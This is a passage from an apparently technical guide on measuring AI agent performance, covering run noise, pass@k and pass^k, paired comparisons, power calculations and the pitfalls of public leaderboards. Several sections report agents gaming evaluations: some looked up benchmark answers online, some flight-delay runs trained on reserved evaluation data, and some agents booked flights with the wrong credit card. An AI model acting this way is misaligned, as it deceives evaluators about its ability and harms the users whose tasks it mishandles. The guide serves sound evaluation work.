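| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0 | 63.8% | 60.6% to 66.6% | 1.6 |

Across all twelve configurations, the gap between the lowest and highest score ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. At temperature zero, the standard deviation was between 1.0 and 1.8 points, and above 1.5 in three of the six. Temperature zero did not reduce the variation for any pairing, and in nano-agent it lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points.

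With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 (1.5 × √2). A change that has no effect would appear to raise the score by 2 points or more about one time in six.

An agent's overall score can stay steady across repeated runs while its results on many individual tasks change. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times, and the overall quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Of the 32 test points behind the index, 15 passed every time, one failed every time, and the other 16 changed from run to run. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) ran five agent configurations five times each on tasks from professional work. Depending on the configuration, 18% to 46% of tasks switched between pass, partial credit and fail.

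A team that cares about only one task can't steady its score by averaging over hundreds of tasks. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran a single task 584 times, asking agents to improve a program that predicts late flights. They scored each result by the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. In the main experiment, six pairings of agent and model ran 52 times each. The average scores of the best and worst pairings differed by 0.0095, while repeated runs of a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107. Three runs were too few to rank such close pairings reliably. When two pairings that shared a model were compared using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

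### Pass@k and pass^k

An average pass rate of 50% could come from an agent that passes each task half the time, or from one that always passes half the tasks and never passes the rest. Pass@k (at least one success in k runs) and pass^k (success in all k) distinguish these agents. The first agent has a pass@3 of 87.5% and a pass^3 of 12.5%, while the second scores 50% on both. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k to measure consistency.

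To estimate either measure, a team runs each task more than k times. Suppose it runs a task ten times and six runs pass. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs. Four of these contain only failures, and 20 contain only successes. Pass@3 is therefore 1 − 4/120, or about 97%, and pass^3 is 20/120, or about 17%. For m runs with c successes, the formulas are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

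pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The team then averages the results over all tasks. Simply cubing the observed 60% would give 22% for pass^3, which on average overstates it.

For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, Bjarnason and colleagues report a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. In a typical set of five runs, the agent would pass about 15% of the tasks every time, 47% never, and the other 37% only some of the time. If it had a 34.4% chance of passing each task, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 only 0.5%. The real figures are much closer together because the tasks vary widely in difficulty, so a team can't work out pass@5 or pass^5 from pass@1 alone.

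Newer agents are inconsistent too. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code attempted operations-research problems three times each. It passed 18 of the 32 easy tasks at least once but only 7 every time. It passed 11 of the 34 hard tasks at least once and only 1 every time.

A high pass@k is useful only if there is a way to pick out the successful run. From three attempts, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka rejected any that broke the task's rules, chose the best of the rest on one set of flights, and scored it on another. Although three attempts were too few to rank the agents, this selection raised the median result by 0.0081, nearly as much as the gap between the best and worst pairings.

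### Taking differences question by question

Two versions that attempt the same questions allow a more precise comparison than their two averages do. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the method. For each question i, let dᵢ be the new version's score minus the old version's. The estimated effect of the change is the mean of these differences, d̄. Its standard error is

SE = s_d / √n, where s_d² = Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n − 1)

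Here n is the number of questions and s_d is the standard deviation of the differences. The 95% interval is d̄ ± 1.96 × SE.

Take the coding agent whose old prompt passed 60 of 100 tasks and whose new prompt passed 63. Suppose the team reran the old prompt under the same conditions, again got 60 passes, and found this pattern:

| | New prompt passes | New prompt fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old prompt passes** | 55 tasks | 5 tasks |
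| **Old prompt fails** | 8 tasks | 32 tasks |

The difference is 0 on 87 tasks, +1 on eight and −1 on five. The mean is 0.03, s_d is about 0.36 and the standard error is 0.036, so the gain is 3 points, plus or minus 7. Treating the two counts as independent gave a margin of 13, so pairing nearly halved the margin without extra runs, although the interval still extends from about −4 to +10.

The margin shrinks because the two versions tend to pass and fail the same tasks. The variance of a difference is

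Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive when the same questions are hard for both versions, and the formula subtracts it twice. If the two versions' scores have equal variance and a correlation of r, the paired margin is √(1 − r) times the unpaired one. A correlation of 0.5 cuts the margin to 71% of its unpaired size, 0.75 cuts it to 50%, and 0.9 cuts it to 32%. In the example, the correlation is about 0.73.

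McNemar's test is also a simple check for pass/fail results. It uses only the 13 tasks on which the prompts disagree, because the other tasks don't show which prompt is better. If the prompts were equally good, each of the 13 would be like a coin toss, equally likely to favour either prompt. Thirteen tosses split 8 to 5 or more unevenly 58% of the time, so this result is weak evidence for the new prompt.

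*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) adapts these tests to repeated runs. It uses McNemar's test to compare which tasks each version passes every time. To catch smaller improvements, such as a rise from one success in three runs to two, it uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the number of successes on each task.

### More runs or more questions

Two kinds of chance affect a paired difference. A change may help on some questions and hurt on others, so the result depends on which questions the team happened to choose. The result on each question also depends on luck in the runs. With K runs of each version on each question, Miller's formulas give

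SE² = (ω² + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/K) / n

where ω² is the variance of the true effect from question to question, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the run noise of the two versions. Extra runs reduce only the run noise, while extra questions reduce everything.

In the coding example s_d² is about 0.13. If 0.03 of that comes from the questions and 0.10 from run noise, the margins are:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs of each version | Margin |
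|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | ±7.1 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | ±4.4 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | ±3.7 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | ±3.2 |

No number of repeats on the original 100 tasks would bring the margin below 3.4 points. With the same 500 runs, running 500 tasks once gives a smaller margin than running 100 tasks five times. But people need time to write and check good tasks, while repeats need only computing, so adding a few repeats is often the easier improvement.

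How much repeats help depends on the size of the run noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both kinds of noise for many model pairs and found that run noise was usually larger in paired comparisons. In one example, two versions of a model in training differed on SWE-bench Verified by 1.7 standard errors when each answered once. Averaging the results over five successive checkpoints of each version increased the difference to 3.5 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. Wang's measurements all come from tests with right and wrong answers, so they may not apply to forecasts.

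Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for repeated runs. Suppose a model answers one true/false question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At temperature zero, it will tend to get the first right and the second wrong on every run. This removes the noise between runs but widens the gap between the two questions from 20 points to 100, and repeats cannot reduce that gap. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found about the same total noise at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but more of it came from the questions at 0.2. Miller advises against changing the temperature to reduce noise, and DeepSWE-preview's 11-point drop is another reason not to change it.

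The spread among repeated runs also understates the uncertainty, because every run uses the same tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a team needs about nine runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, and about 36 for a 1-point improvement. Those numbers apply to performance on the same 500 tasks. To know whether the improvement extends to other software bugs, a team has to account for the choice of tasks too. Repeated runs also don't remove a constant bias, such as a memory limit that hurts one version more than the other.

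### The bootstrap, and questions that belong together

The standard-error formula suits a simple average. BTF-3's pooled score, which counts each numeric question three times, needs a more flexible method. FutureSearch uses the bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty by drawing new question sets from the existing one:

1. Compute the difference between the two versions on every question.
2. Draw n questions at random from the n in the set, putting each one back after drawing it. Some questions will come up two or three times and others not at all.
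3. Compute the average difference on the drawn questions, with whatever weights the real score uses.
4. Repeat the draw several thousand times. FutureSearch uses 5,000 draws for the intervals on its leaderboard.
5. Sort the results and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range that remains is the 95% interval.

For the coding agent, one draw might contain ten tasks that only the new prompt passed and four that only the old one passed, a gain of 6 points. Another might give a loss of 1 point. Each difference includes random variation from the runs, so the spread of these results reflects run noise as well as the choice of questions. For a plain average over many questions, the bootstrap and the formula should give nearly the same interval, and Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary there.

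Both methods assume that the questions are independent, but often they are not. Liptay and colleagues report that BTF-2 has groups of questions about Gaza diplomacy, Iran's nuclear programme and the COP30 climate talks. If a new prompt makes the agent more sceptical about diplomatic deals, and the Gaza negotiations stall, the agent's scores will improve on the whole group at once. Ten such questions therefore provide less evidence than ten independent ones.

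Miller recommends computing the standard error from clusters of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was 10% larger. As a rough guide, if questions come in groups of m and the differences within a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five questions per topic and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8 and the margin of error is about a third wider.

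With the bootstrap, the team draws whole groups instead of single questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this by drawing all the paraphrases of a question together. Repeated runs of a task should also be drawn as a group. A team that runs 100 tasks five times each has 100 groups of five results, and treating them as 500 separate tasks would make the interval too narrow.

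### When intervals overlap but the difference is real

On the BTF-3 leaderboard, FutureSearch lists its own system at 0.116 (95% interval 0.109 to 0.123) and Claude Opus 5 at 0.120 (0.113 to 0.128). The intervals mostly overlap, but the paired difference is 0.005 (the listed scores are rounded), and FutureSearch reports that a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times.

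Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap is a poor way to test whether the scores differ, even when the scores are independent. If each score has a margin of error of h, the intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are 2h apart, but a difference of about 1.4h is statistically significant. When both versions answer the same questions, the separate intervals are even less useful, because most of their width comes from the mix of easy and hard questions, which affects both versions alike.

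The published figures show roughly how much pairing helps here. If the two scores were independent, the margin on their difference would be about ±0.010, twice the difference. A difference that chance would produce less than once in a thousand times must be at least 3.3 standard errors, so the paired margin is at most about ±0.003. By the √(1 − r) rule, the correlation between the two systems' scores must be about 0.9 or more.

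Part of that correlation arises because one of the agent runs that FutureSearch's system combines is by Opus 5, so the two tend to miss on the same questions. The result is still good evidence that the combined system forecasts these questions better than Opus 5 alone, but a team comparing two agents with less in common should not expect to detect a difference of 0.005 so easily. Scores can also be highly correlated without shared forecasts. For example, the scores of Claude Opus 4.8 in FutureSearch's harness and in the kit from the model's vendor have a correlation of 0.91.

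Some of the system's lead may also come from averaging alone. If an agent's forecasts on a question scatter around their mean with a standard deviation of σ, their average squared error is σ² higher than the squared error of the mean forecast. When Liptay and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 eight times on 200 difficult questions, the forecasts for 75 of the questions fell on both sides of 50%. The average σ was 0.08, so averaging the eight forecasts would have improved the Brier score by at least 0.006. To measure one version more precisely, a team should average the scores of its runs. If the team averages the forecasts instead, it is testing a different and better version, and should average the other version's forecasts too.

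### How many questions a comparison needs

Before running an experiment, a team can use an earlier result to estimate how many questions it will need. FutureSearch reports that its system led Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort by 0.010, with a margin of about ±0.003 on 1,810 questions. Turning the standard-error formula round gives

s_d = 0.003 × √1,810 / 1.96 ≈ 0.065

This is approximate, because the margin is rounded and the score is weighted. With the same s_d, other question sets would give these margins:

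| Questions | Margin on the difference |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±0.018 |
| 300 | ±0.007 |
| 1,810 | ±0.003 |
| 7,240 | ±0.0015 |

The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions. A measured lead of 0.010 would just exceed the margin with 300 questions but would be well within it with 50.

A margin as small as the expected difference is not enough. If the true difference equals the margin, half of all experiments will measure something smaller and come out inconclusive. The usual target is an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which statisticians call 80% power. It requires the true difference δ to be about 2.8 standard errors, so

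n = (2.8 × s_d / δ)²

With an s_d of 0.065, a team needs about 330 questions to detect a difference of 0.010, 1,325 for 0.005, and 3,700 for 0.003.

s_d depends on the pair of versions as well as on the questions. In BTF-2, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.009 better than Gemini 3.0 Pro on identical summaries and prompts, with a 95% interval of 0.002 to 0.016. That margin of ±0.007 on 1,417 questions implies an s_d of about 0.13, twice the BTF-3 figure. The main reason may be that each Gemini score came from single forecasts, while FutureSearch's system averages out some of its run noise.

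Doubling s_d quadruples the number of questions needed. For a pair like the two Geminis, BTF-2 has 80% power only for differences of about 0.010 or more. Liptay and colleagues give its limit as 0.004, which must apply to more closely matched forecasters. The Gemini result is good evidence that the newer model is better in this setup, but it is consistent with both an improvement of 0.002, which would hardly matter, and one of 0.016, which would be large.

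When there is only one task, the same reasoning gives the number of runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka use 16 × (standard deviation)² / (difference)² runs for each version. This formula gives about 21 runs per version to detect the improvement from a larger model, and between 39 and 113 to separate the best and worst agents on the same model. They warn that differences chosen after seeing the data look larger than they are. It is safer to plan for the smallest difference that would change the team's decision.

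### "Not significant" does not mean "equal"

A result is not significant when its interval includes zero, but the interval may also include large differences. The coding agent's interval runs from −4 to +10 points, so the new prompt might be a little worse or much better. A team that recorded this result as "no difference" might discard a valuable change.

FutureSearch describes Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 as a statistical tie on about 1,900 questions. They differed by 0.0005, and chance would produce a gap at least that large 85% of the time. Those two numbers imply a margin of error of roughly ±0.005. A real difference of 0.010 is therefore very unlikely, but the data are compatible with one of 0.004, which is nearly the size of the lead that FutureSearch's system has over Opus 5. FutureSearch expects the tie to persist on a question set several times larger. It would if the real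 difference is close to 0.0005, but the experiment does not establish that.

To show that two versions are equivalent, a team has to decide beforehand how large a difference it will ignore. If it would accept a loss of up to 2 points in return for a cheaper model, it can switch once the whole interval lies above −2. An interval of −1 to +1.5 would meet that condition, but one of −4 to +10 would not. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* fixes its equivalence bounds in advance for this reason. It also compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. Any team can run the same check by running its current version twice and comparing the results as if they came from two versions. If much more than 5% of such comparisons show significant differences, either something that should be constant in the experiment is varying or the intervals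 are too narrow.

The 5% applies to each comparison separately. FutureSearch's leaderboard compares nine agents in 36 pairs. Even if all nine were equally good, one or two of those pairs would probably look significant. A team that tries twenty prompts and keeps the best has the same problem.

### When a few questions decide the result

A mean difference can come from many small changes or from a few large ones. Suppose a new prompt lowers the squared error by 0.01 on 90 questions and raises it by 0.19 on the other 10. The improvements total 0.9 and the losses 1.9, so the average Brier score is worse by 0.01 even though the new prompt did better on 90% of the questions. Something like this happened when Opus 4.8 in its vendor's kit won 51% of questions and still had the worse average.

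Both numbers are correct. Someone who makes one large bet on each forecast should care about the 10 bad misses. The misses are also useful to a developer, because they may share a cause that a line in the prompt could correct, such as a habit of trusting official deadlines. The developer should list the questions with the largest differences and read the records of those runs. The developer should then test any explanation on new questions, because it is easy to find one that fits ten cases.

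Extreme results can also come from runs that broke the rules. In the main flight-delay experiment, 10 of the 312 runs either trained on data reserved for evaluation or used information from the batch of flights they were scoring. Those ten included the seven highest-scoring runs. Removing all ten lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770 but hardly changed the spread between the pairings' averages. A team looking only at averages would have missed the violations, and a team that shipped the highest-scoring program would have shipped one that broke the rules.

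FutureSearch notes that the Brier score barely separates a forecast of 3% from one of 0.3%, although the odds differ tenfold. If the event does not happen, the squared errors are 0.0009 and 0.000009, both negligible compared with a typical miss. If it does happen, they are 0.941 and 0.994. A team whose users depend on warnings of rare events could add a logarithmic score, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better, and when the rare event occurs, the 3% forecast scores 3.5 and the 0.3% forecast scores 5.8.

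## What public leaderboards can and cannot tell a developer

Submitting a new version to a public leaderboard and seeing whether it moves up seems like less work than running a paired comparison. According to FutureSearch, live contests are so slow that teams tend to release whatever looked good in development and use the leaderboard to judge it later. How much they can learn this way depends on what stays the same between two submissions.

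A static leaderboard, such as the one for Terminal-Bench, ranks agents on a fixed set of public tasks. Developers usually run their own agents and submit the scores. A live tournament gives all its entrants new questions about future events and scores their forecasts once the outcomes are known.

| Condition | Two entries on a static leaderboard | Two bots in one live season | One bot in two live seasons |
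|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Same, until the maintainers change them | Same, if both bots answer them all | Different |
| Evidence available | Same, if the environment is frozen | Nearly the same | Different |
| Model, harness and spending | Each entrant chooses | Each entrant chooses | Same, if neither the developer nor the provider changed anything |
| Could an agent find the answers? | Yes, in training data or online | No | No |
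| Do rivals affect the score? | No | Yes | Yes |

On a static leaderboard, the gap between two developers' entries may come from the model, the harness, the machine or the number of attempts. Changing only the harness shifted Claude Opus 4.5's score on SWE-bench Pro by almost 10 points. A developer comparing two versions of one agent can control these factors by running both privately on the public tasks, but then the leaderboard ranking adds nothing to the comparison.

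### A season of FutureEval

FutureEval is a series of tournaments for forecasting bots on Metaculus. It runs three seasons a year, each with 300 to 500 questions and $50,000 in prizes (Metaculus, 2026). In spring 2026, for example, bots had to forecast how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Bots receive the questions through an API and must forecast without human help. Under the 2024 rules, each question stayed open for 24 hours, the site hid the crowd's forecast during that time, and only the bot's forecast at the close counted.

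In the spring 2026 season, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions published between 7 January and 15 April. Most were due to resolve by 8 May and the last by 31 May. The full analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), came out on 2 September. A developer who changed a prompt at the start of January would have seen some scores within weeks but waited more than four months for the complete result.

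Metaculus also runs MiniBench, a series of two-week contests with about 60 questions each, to give developers faster feedback. Software writes and resolves those questions, and Metaculus expects somewhat noisier results.

### How the peer score works

FutureEval scores each bot against the rest of the field. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* starts from the logarithmic (log) score, here without the minus sign used in the previous section, so higher is better. The peer score is 100 times the average difference between one forecaster's log score and everyone else's:

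peer score = 100 × (ln p − average of ln q)

Here p is the forecaster's probability for the actual outcome, and each q is another forecaster's probability for the same outcome. The scores on any question add up to zero, so one bot can gain points only if others lose them. FutureEval uses a "spot" version, which counts the forecast at a single moment.

Suppose three bots each forecast one event in spring and a similar one in summer, and both events happen:

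| Bot | Spring forecast | Spring peer score | Summer forecast | Summer peer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged bot | 70% | +24.5 | 70% | −13.4 |
| Rival A | 60% | +1.4 | 80% | +6.7 |
| Rival B | 50% | −25.9 | 80% | +6.7 |

The unchanged bot's forecast had a squared error of 0.09 both times, but the bot fell from first place to last because its rivals improved. If its developer had improved it enough to forecast 75% in summer, its score would have fallen by 31 points, to −6.5, despite the improvement.

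Something like this seems to have happened to Metaculus's own bots, which run many different models on a prompt that has barely changed since 2024. The bot using OpenAI's o3 finished second in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026 it was fourth among Metaculus's bots, but only the best of those made the top 20 of the full field. Stronger rivals are probably the main reason for the drop, but the model's knowledge was also a year older and the questions were different. A developer cannot tell from the rank how much each factor contributed.

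A bot's place in the tournament depends on the sum of its scores, and a question it doesn't answer counts as zero. This discourages developers from answering only a few questions and hoping to get lucky, but it also means that an outage can look like poor forecasting. In spring 2026, a bot entered as "futuresearch" finished 41st after answering only 51 questions, although its average score was high enough for the top five.

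Metaculus keeps a separate leaderboard for comparing models over time. It runs each model with a simple fixed prompt, compares the models head to head, and sets GPT-4o's skill at zero. Because this reference point is fixed, scores do not fall just because the field gets stronger. But the leaderboard ranks models in Metaculus's own harness, so developers cannot use it to check whether their own prompts or tools have improved.

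### Why nobody can replay last season

A developer who entered a new prompt in spring cannot use the leaderboard to find out what the old one would have scored. The score would be easy to calculate from the rivals' recorded forecasts, but the old prompt's forecasts are missing. Running the old prompt now would not recover them, because the live web contains the outcomes and the model may have changed.

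Comparing the old prompt's autumn score with the new one's spring score doesn't help either. As FutureSearch points out, the news, the mix of questions and the other bots all changed in the meantime.

Changing the prompt halfway through a season keeps the field of competitors more stable, but the two prompts are then tested on different questions. The spring winner, GreeneiBot2, averaged 18.9 points on 288 questions, with a 95% interval of 15.2 to 22.6. That implies a standard deviation of about 32 points per question. If its developer had switched prompts after 144 questions, the difference between the two halves would have had a margin of about ±7 points. First and tenth place were only 5 points apart, so a change big enough to move a bot from tenth to first could have gone undetected. Comparing prompts across two successive rounds of MiniBench would give a margin of roughly ±11 points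 if the scores vary as much.

A developer can do a controlled experiment on live questions by running both prompts on every new question, submitting one forecast and saving the other, then scoring both when the question resolves. If the two prompts' scores had a correlation of 0.9, a full season would give a margin of about ±1.7 points. But the test takes months and doubles the running cost, and each further idea needs another set of runs.

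Live questions also make it hard to find out why a forecast failed. The developer can read the agent's record and see, for example, that it never found a crucial court ruling. But by then the ruling and its consequences are widely reported online, so the developer can't test a better search on that question.

This may be why the advice entrants share is uncertain. Metaculus surveys bot makers about their methods and what others should learn from them. It warns that few of them are well equipped to run controlled tests, so some of the lessons are probably shared misconceptions. It also reports the winner's description of GreeneiBot2, which runs several research services in parallel and combines repeated forecasts, but does not claim that these methods are why it won.

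### Testing many variants and publishing one

The best-known dispute over a public leaderboard concerns Chatbot Arena, which ranks chat models rather than agents. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data covering 2 million of these contests and 243 models. They found that some companies had tested many private variants of a model and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 private variants in a single month before releasing Llama 4.

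Choosing the best of many noisy scores exaggerates quality. If 27 variants are equally good, the highest score will on average be about two standard deviations above their true score. The exaggeration in points therefore depends on the size of the standard deviation, which the researchers and Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard, disagreed about. Arena rejected the claim that private testing could add 100 points, saying the figure came from a simulation whose spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning 64% of contests, and an 11-point lead means winning fewer than 52%.

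Arena's figure implies a standard deviation of about 5 points. The standard deviation would have to be about 44 for luck alone to add 100 points across 50 equally good variants. Real variants differ in quality, which widens the spread, but then part of the gain comes from choosing a variant that Arena's voters really do prefer. Arena also argues that new votes after release soon correct for any lucky start. Its objection to the 100-point figure is therefore fairly strong, though it doesn't address the complaint that outsiders never saw the discarded scores.

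Singh and colleagues also objected to unequal access to data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the contests. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses a language model to judge answers to a fixed set of 500 prompts, so the result does not show what would happen with human voters.

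Another disagreement was mostly about which models count as open. Arena said the researchers had put open models' share of the contests at only 8.8%, and that the true share was 40.9%. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with downloadable weights, which add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Arena was defending its own product, and several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its models in the Arena. They say their experience of submitting models prompted the study.

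Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score and to cap the number of private variants, suggesting a limit of three at a time. Soon afterwards, on 27 May, LMArena (2025), as the operator then called itself, issued a new policy that did neither. The policy lets every provider test multiple variants and lists only publicly released models. If a provider has tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena marks the released model's score as "provisional" until the model has 2,000 new votes. LMArena also promised to publish a list of retired models and, from July 2025, all the votes behind the leaderboard, so that others could recompute the ranking.

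A static leaderboard receives no new votes that could correct a lucky score. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points for one coding agent. With that much variation, a developer who ran the agent ten times and submitted the best result would score about 2.3 points higher on average than with a single run, without improving the agent.

### Accuracy without cost

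Most rankings also leave out what each score cost. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Benedikt Stroebl and others at Princeton University argued that rankings based only on accuracy had encouraged needlessly complex and expensive agents. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, they compared some leading agents that used elaborate search and self-criticism with much simpler strategies, such as calling the same model again when its code failed the example tests, or trying a cheap model first and a more expensive one only after a failure. The simple strategies were about as accurate and cost far less. Much of the apparent benefit of the elaborate designs may therefore have come from extra attempts.

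The same group and other researchers then built a leaderboard that addresses these problems. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes software that runs many agents in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines and records every model call and its price. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or just under $2 each. Before this, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of the models in the same harness.

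The leaderboard plots accuracy against cost and marks the agents that give the highest accuracy for a given budget. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest models, was among them on seven of the nine benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive, was among them on one of the eight it was tested on. On a set of scientific programming tasks, o4-mini and GPT-5 both scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much. On a web-navigation benchmark, two combinations of model and harness scored within 2 points of each other, but one cost $171 and the other $1,577. A developer looking only at accuracy would have missed these large differences in cost.

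One of the weaker findings, from Kapoor and colleagues, is that more reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. If extra reasoning made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss, a count at least that high would occur about one time in five. "High" effort for the Claude models also meant a budget of only 4,096 tokens. The result is a good reason not to assume that extra reasoning helps, but it does not show that extra reasoning lowers accuracy.

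Reading the logs revealed problems that were not visible in the scores. Some agents searched for the benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task, and in eight cases on one benchmark they found them. Others booked flights with the wrong credit card, which lowers an agent's leaderboard score no more than giving no answer. One harness, taken from the official code for the τ-bench customer-service tasks, included benchmark questions among the examples in its prompt. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs that used it, and they excluded those runs.

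A developer can use the leaderboard to shortlist models and harnesses, but it is less suited to judging a small revision. Its coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified Mini, has only 50 tasks, so a single pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ±14 points. But the researchers have released their software, which a developer can use to run the old and new versions side by side.

### What an outside scoreboard adds

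FutureSearch has its own large benchmark but treats live tournaments as the "test of record", because somebody else chooses the questions and grades the answers. A company can make mistakes in its own benchmark that favour its own agent, such as leaving out web pages that only a different search strategy would find. Entrants in a live tournament also can't have learned the answers in training, because the events haven't happened yet.

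Outside contests also show how an agent compares with rivals whose methods are secret. A team can improve its agent all year and still fall behind those rivals, and its private tests would not reveal that. FutureEval compares bots with people as well, by having ten professional forecasters answer about a hundred of each season's questions. The forecasters beat the ten best bots by an average of 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 points in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points for summer 2026. Neither of the 2026 gaps was statistically significant. Developers can learn from these results that the best bots are now close to expert forecasters, but not which changes brought them there.

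### Comparing entrants who answered different questions

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a live benchmark with 500 new yes/no questions every two weeks. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Software generates the other half, the "dataset" questions, from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. Entrants join at different times, so many have never answered the same questions. An ordinary Brier score would favour entrants who got easier questions.

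Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explain how the benchmark corrects for this. Each forecaster's score is adjusted by the estimated difficulty of each question. For dataset questions, the estimate comes from a two-way fixed effects model:

score = forecaster effect + question effect + chance

Entrants who answered both old and new questions link the two groups. Suppose these are the average Brier scores:

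| Forecaster | 2024 questions | 2025 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.10 | – |
| Older model | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Newer model | – | 0.16 |

The older model scored 0.05 worse on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 questions, so the method treats the 2025 questions as 0.05 harder. With that adjustment, the newer model would have scored about 0.11 on the 2024 questions, which narrows its gap to the experts from 0.06 to 0.01.

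This assumes that the older model forecasts as well in 2025 as it did in 2024. If its ageing training data had made it worse by 0.02, the new questions would be only 0.03 harder, and the newer model's equivalent score would be 0.13. ForecastBench limits this risk by leaving models out of the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. Like item response theory, the method also assumes that each question is equally difficult for every entrant.

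For market questions, the main leaderboard measures difficulty by the squared error of the market's price on the day forecasts are due. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis with published code, Dominus (2026) calculates the adjusted score for superforecasters, people with a record of exceptionally accurate forecasting. They had a Brier score of 0.083 on 57 questions where the market scored 0.100, so their adjusted score is −0.017. An agent that scored 0.070 on questions where the market scored 0.060 would have a better raw score but rank below them, because its adjusted score would be +0.010.

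This adjustment is fair only if an entrant's advantage over the market is the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus tested that on 423,396 forecasts. When the market's error rose by 0.10, the average entrant's rose by only about 0.07, so the adjustment favors average entrants who get hard questions. Correcting for this moved the superforecasters' score only slightly, from −0.0173 to −0.0179, because their questions were not unusually hard or easy and difficulty affects strong forecasters less.

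Even a fair adjustment cannot make up for a lack of shared questions. ForecastBench last collected the superforecasters' forecasts in July 2024, and GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, shared no questions with them. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, but cautioned that the comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

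Adjusting for difficulty also doesn't show where an entrant's accuracy comes from. On the main leaderboard, the prompts for market questions include a recent market price. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. If an agent did well by copying prices, its developer might have made it more likely to copy without improving its forecasting.

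ForecastBench converts the adjusted scores to a 0–100 "Brier Index", on which higher is better, and this conversion can make an unchanged forecaster appear to get worse. For market questions, Dominus gives the formula as

index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C))

where C is the average difficulty of all the resolved market questions. C rose by 37% between April and August 2026 as harder questions resolved. Over those months the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts and their adjusted score was still −0.0173. A developer who follows one agent on ForecastBench should therefore track its adjusted score, or compare its index with another entrant's on the same day.

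## How evaluation on demand changes development

FutureSearch enters live tournaments but does most of its development on questions that have already resolved. Its developers can score a new version of its forecaster on the company's own benchmark, BTF-3, within hours instead of months, so they can test an idea, read the failures and try another in the same week.

### One change, from edit to decision

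Suppose FutureSearch adds an instruction telling its agent to list the ways its forecast could turn out wrong. The test would run like this:

1. The developers add that instruction and change nothing else, which makes a new version.
2. The new version forecasts every question in BTF-3, which had 1,907 when FutureSearch described the process. On each one, the agent starts at a simulated date, runs dozens of searches, reads dozens of saved pages and commits to a forecast.
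3. A program scores the forecasts against the recorded outcomes. If the developers make the change on Monday, they have all the scores within hours.
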